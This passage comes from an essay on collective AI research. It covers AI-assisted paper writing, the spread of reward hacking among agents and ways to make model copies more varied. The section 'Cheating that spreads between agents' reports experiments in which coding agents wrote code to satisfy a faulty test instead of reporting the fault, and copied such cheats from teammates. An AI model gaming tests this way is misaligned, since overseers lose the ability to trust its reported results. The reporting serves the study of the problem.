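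The closest evidence concerns people who write with AI. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, analysed about two million papers from 2021 to 2024. From 2023 onwards, an author's papers within a given field tended to have higher disruption scores when more of their text looked AI-written. In 2021, papers with more of this text tended to have lower scores than the same author's other papers in the field.

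This is weak evidence about AI researchers, because people may have supplied all the ideas. The study counted citations for at most two years, and a language model that suggests different references could change a paper's disruption score without changing what the paper discovered. Still, the study found no sign that AI assistance makes papers less disruptive.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

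Agents that start out behaving differently can also become alike by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or break its instructions by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

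With the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, and the cheats agents saw in the record were almost always marked as rejected. About a third of the agents still cheated after seeing one.

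A research result can look well confirmed when it is not. If agents cheated independently 7 percent of the time, at least three of any five would cheat on about one problem in 300. Once all five have seen a cheat accepted, a majority will almost certainly cheat. Repeating the work with more copies then provides no protection, because the shared record has made their errors correlated.

Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Three rounds after the first agents copied the planted cheat, 30 percent of agents were cheating, but only 12 percent were when honest agents posted warnings. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

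Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In most of the experiments, Vaid supplied the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how easily cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Some teams did start cheating on their own, mainly because they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

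Handing work to a new agent seems to reduce later cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record and 39 percent for new agents that took over with only their predecessors' notes. A laboratory could also hide rejected work from other agents, but they might then repeat one another's failures.

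### Making copies differ

Trammell accepts that copies of a current model are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. He argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. But he expects the problem to be temporary. Artificial neural networks are far easier to change than brains, so further training and learning on the job should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

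That seems plausible, and developers have a strong incentive to try. The results so far suggest it will take more than telling copies to play different roles or combining models from different companies, since both leave a lot of overlap. Training copies on different problems for months might work better, but it would lose some of the advantages of copying. The developer would have to pay for each kind of training separately, and the copies would no longer share the same habits and background knowledge.

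James Evans, a co-author of the 2019 study, is optimistic about groups of agents if people organise them well. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next leap in intelligence will be "plural, social", as they think earlier ones were. Language and writing, for example, let people build on knowledge that no individual could have gathered. They expect progress to come from societies of agents and people with specialised roles and structured disagreement, and treat conflict between agents as a resource. They note that AI developers have used almost none of the past century of social science research on team size, hierarchy and conflict.

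Their main evidence that disagreement helps reasoning comes from single models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning starts to resemble a debate between several points of view, and strengthening this tendency makes the model more accurate. But if one copy can produce this debate by itself, the benefit of disagreement is a weaker reason to run a thousand copies.

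Evans and colleagues also propose building institutions for agents. They write that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Such roles could stop agents from agreeing too quickly and give one agent the job of looking for faults in another's work. They would be less useful against mistakes that come from training. If the judge, attorneys and jury are all copies of one model, an argument that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest.
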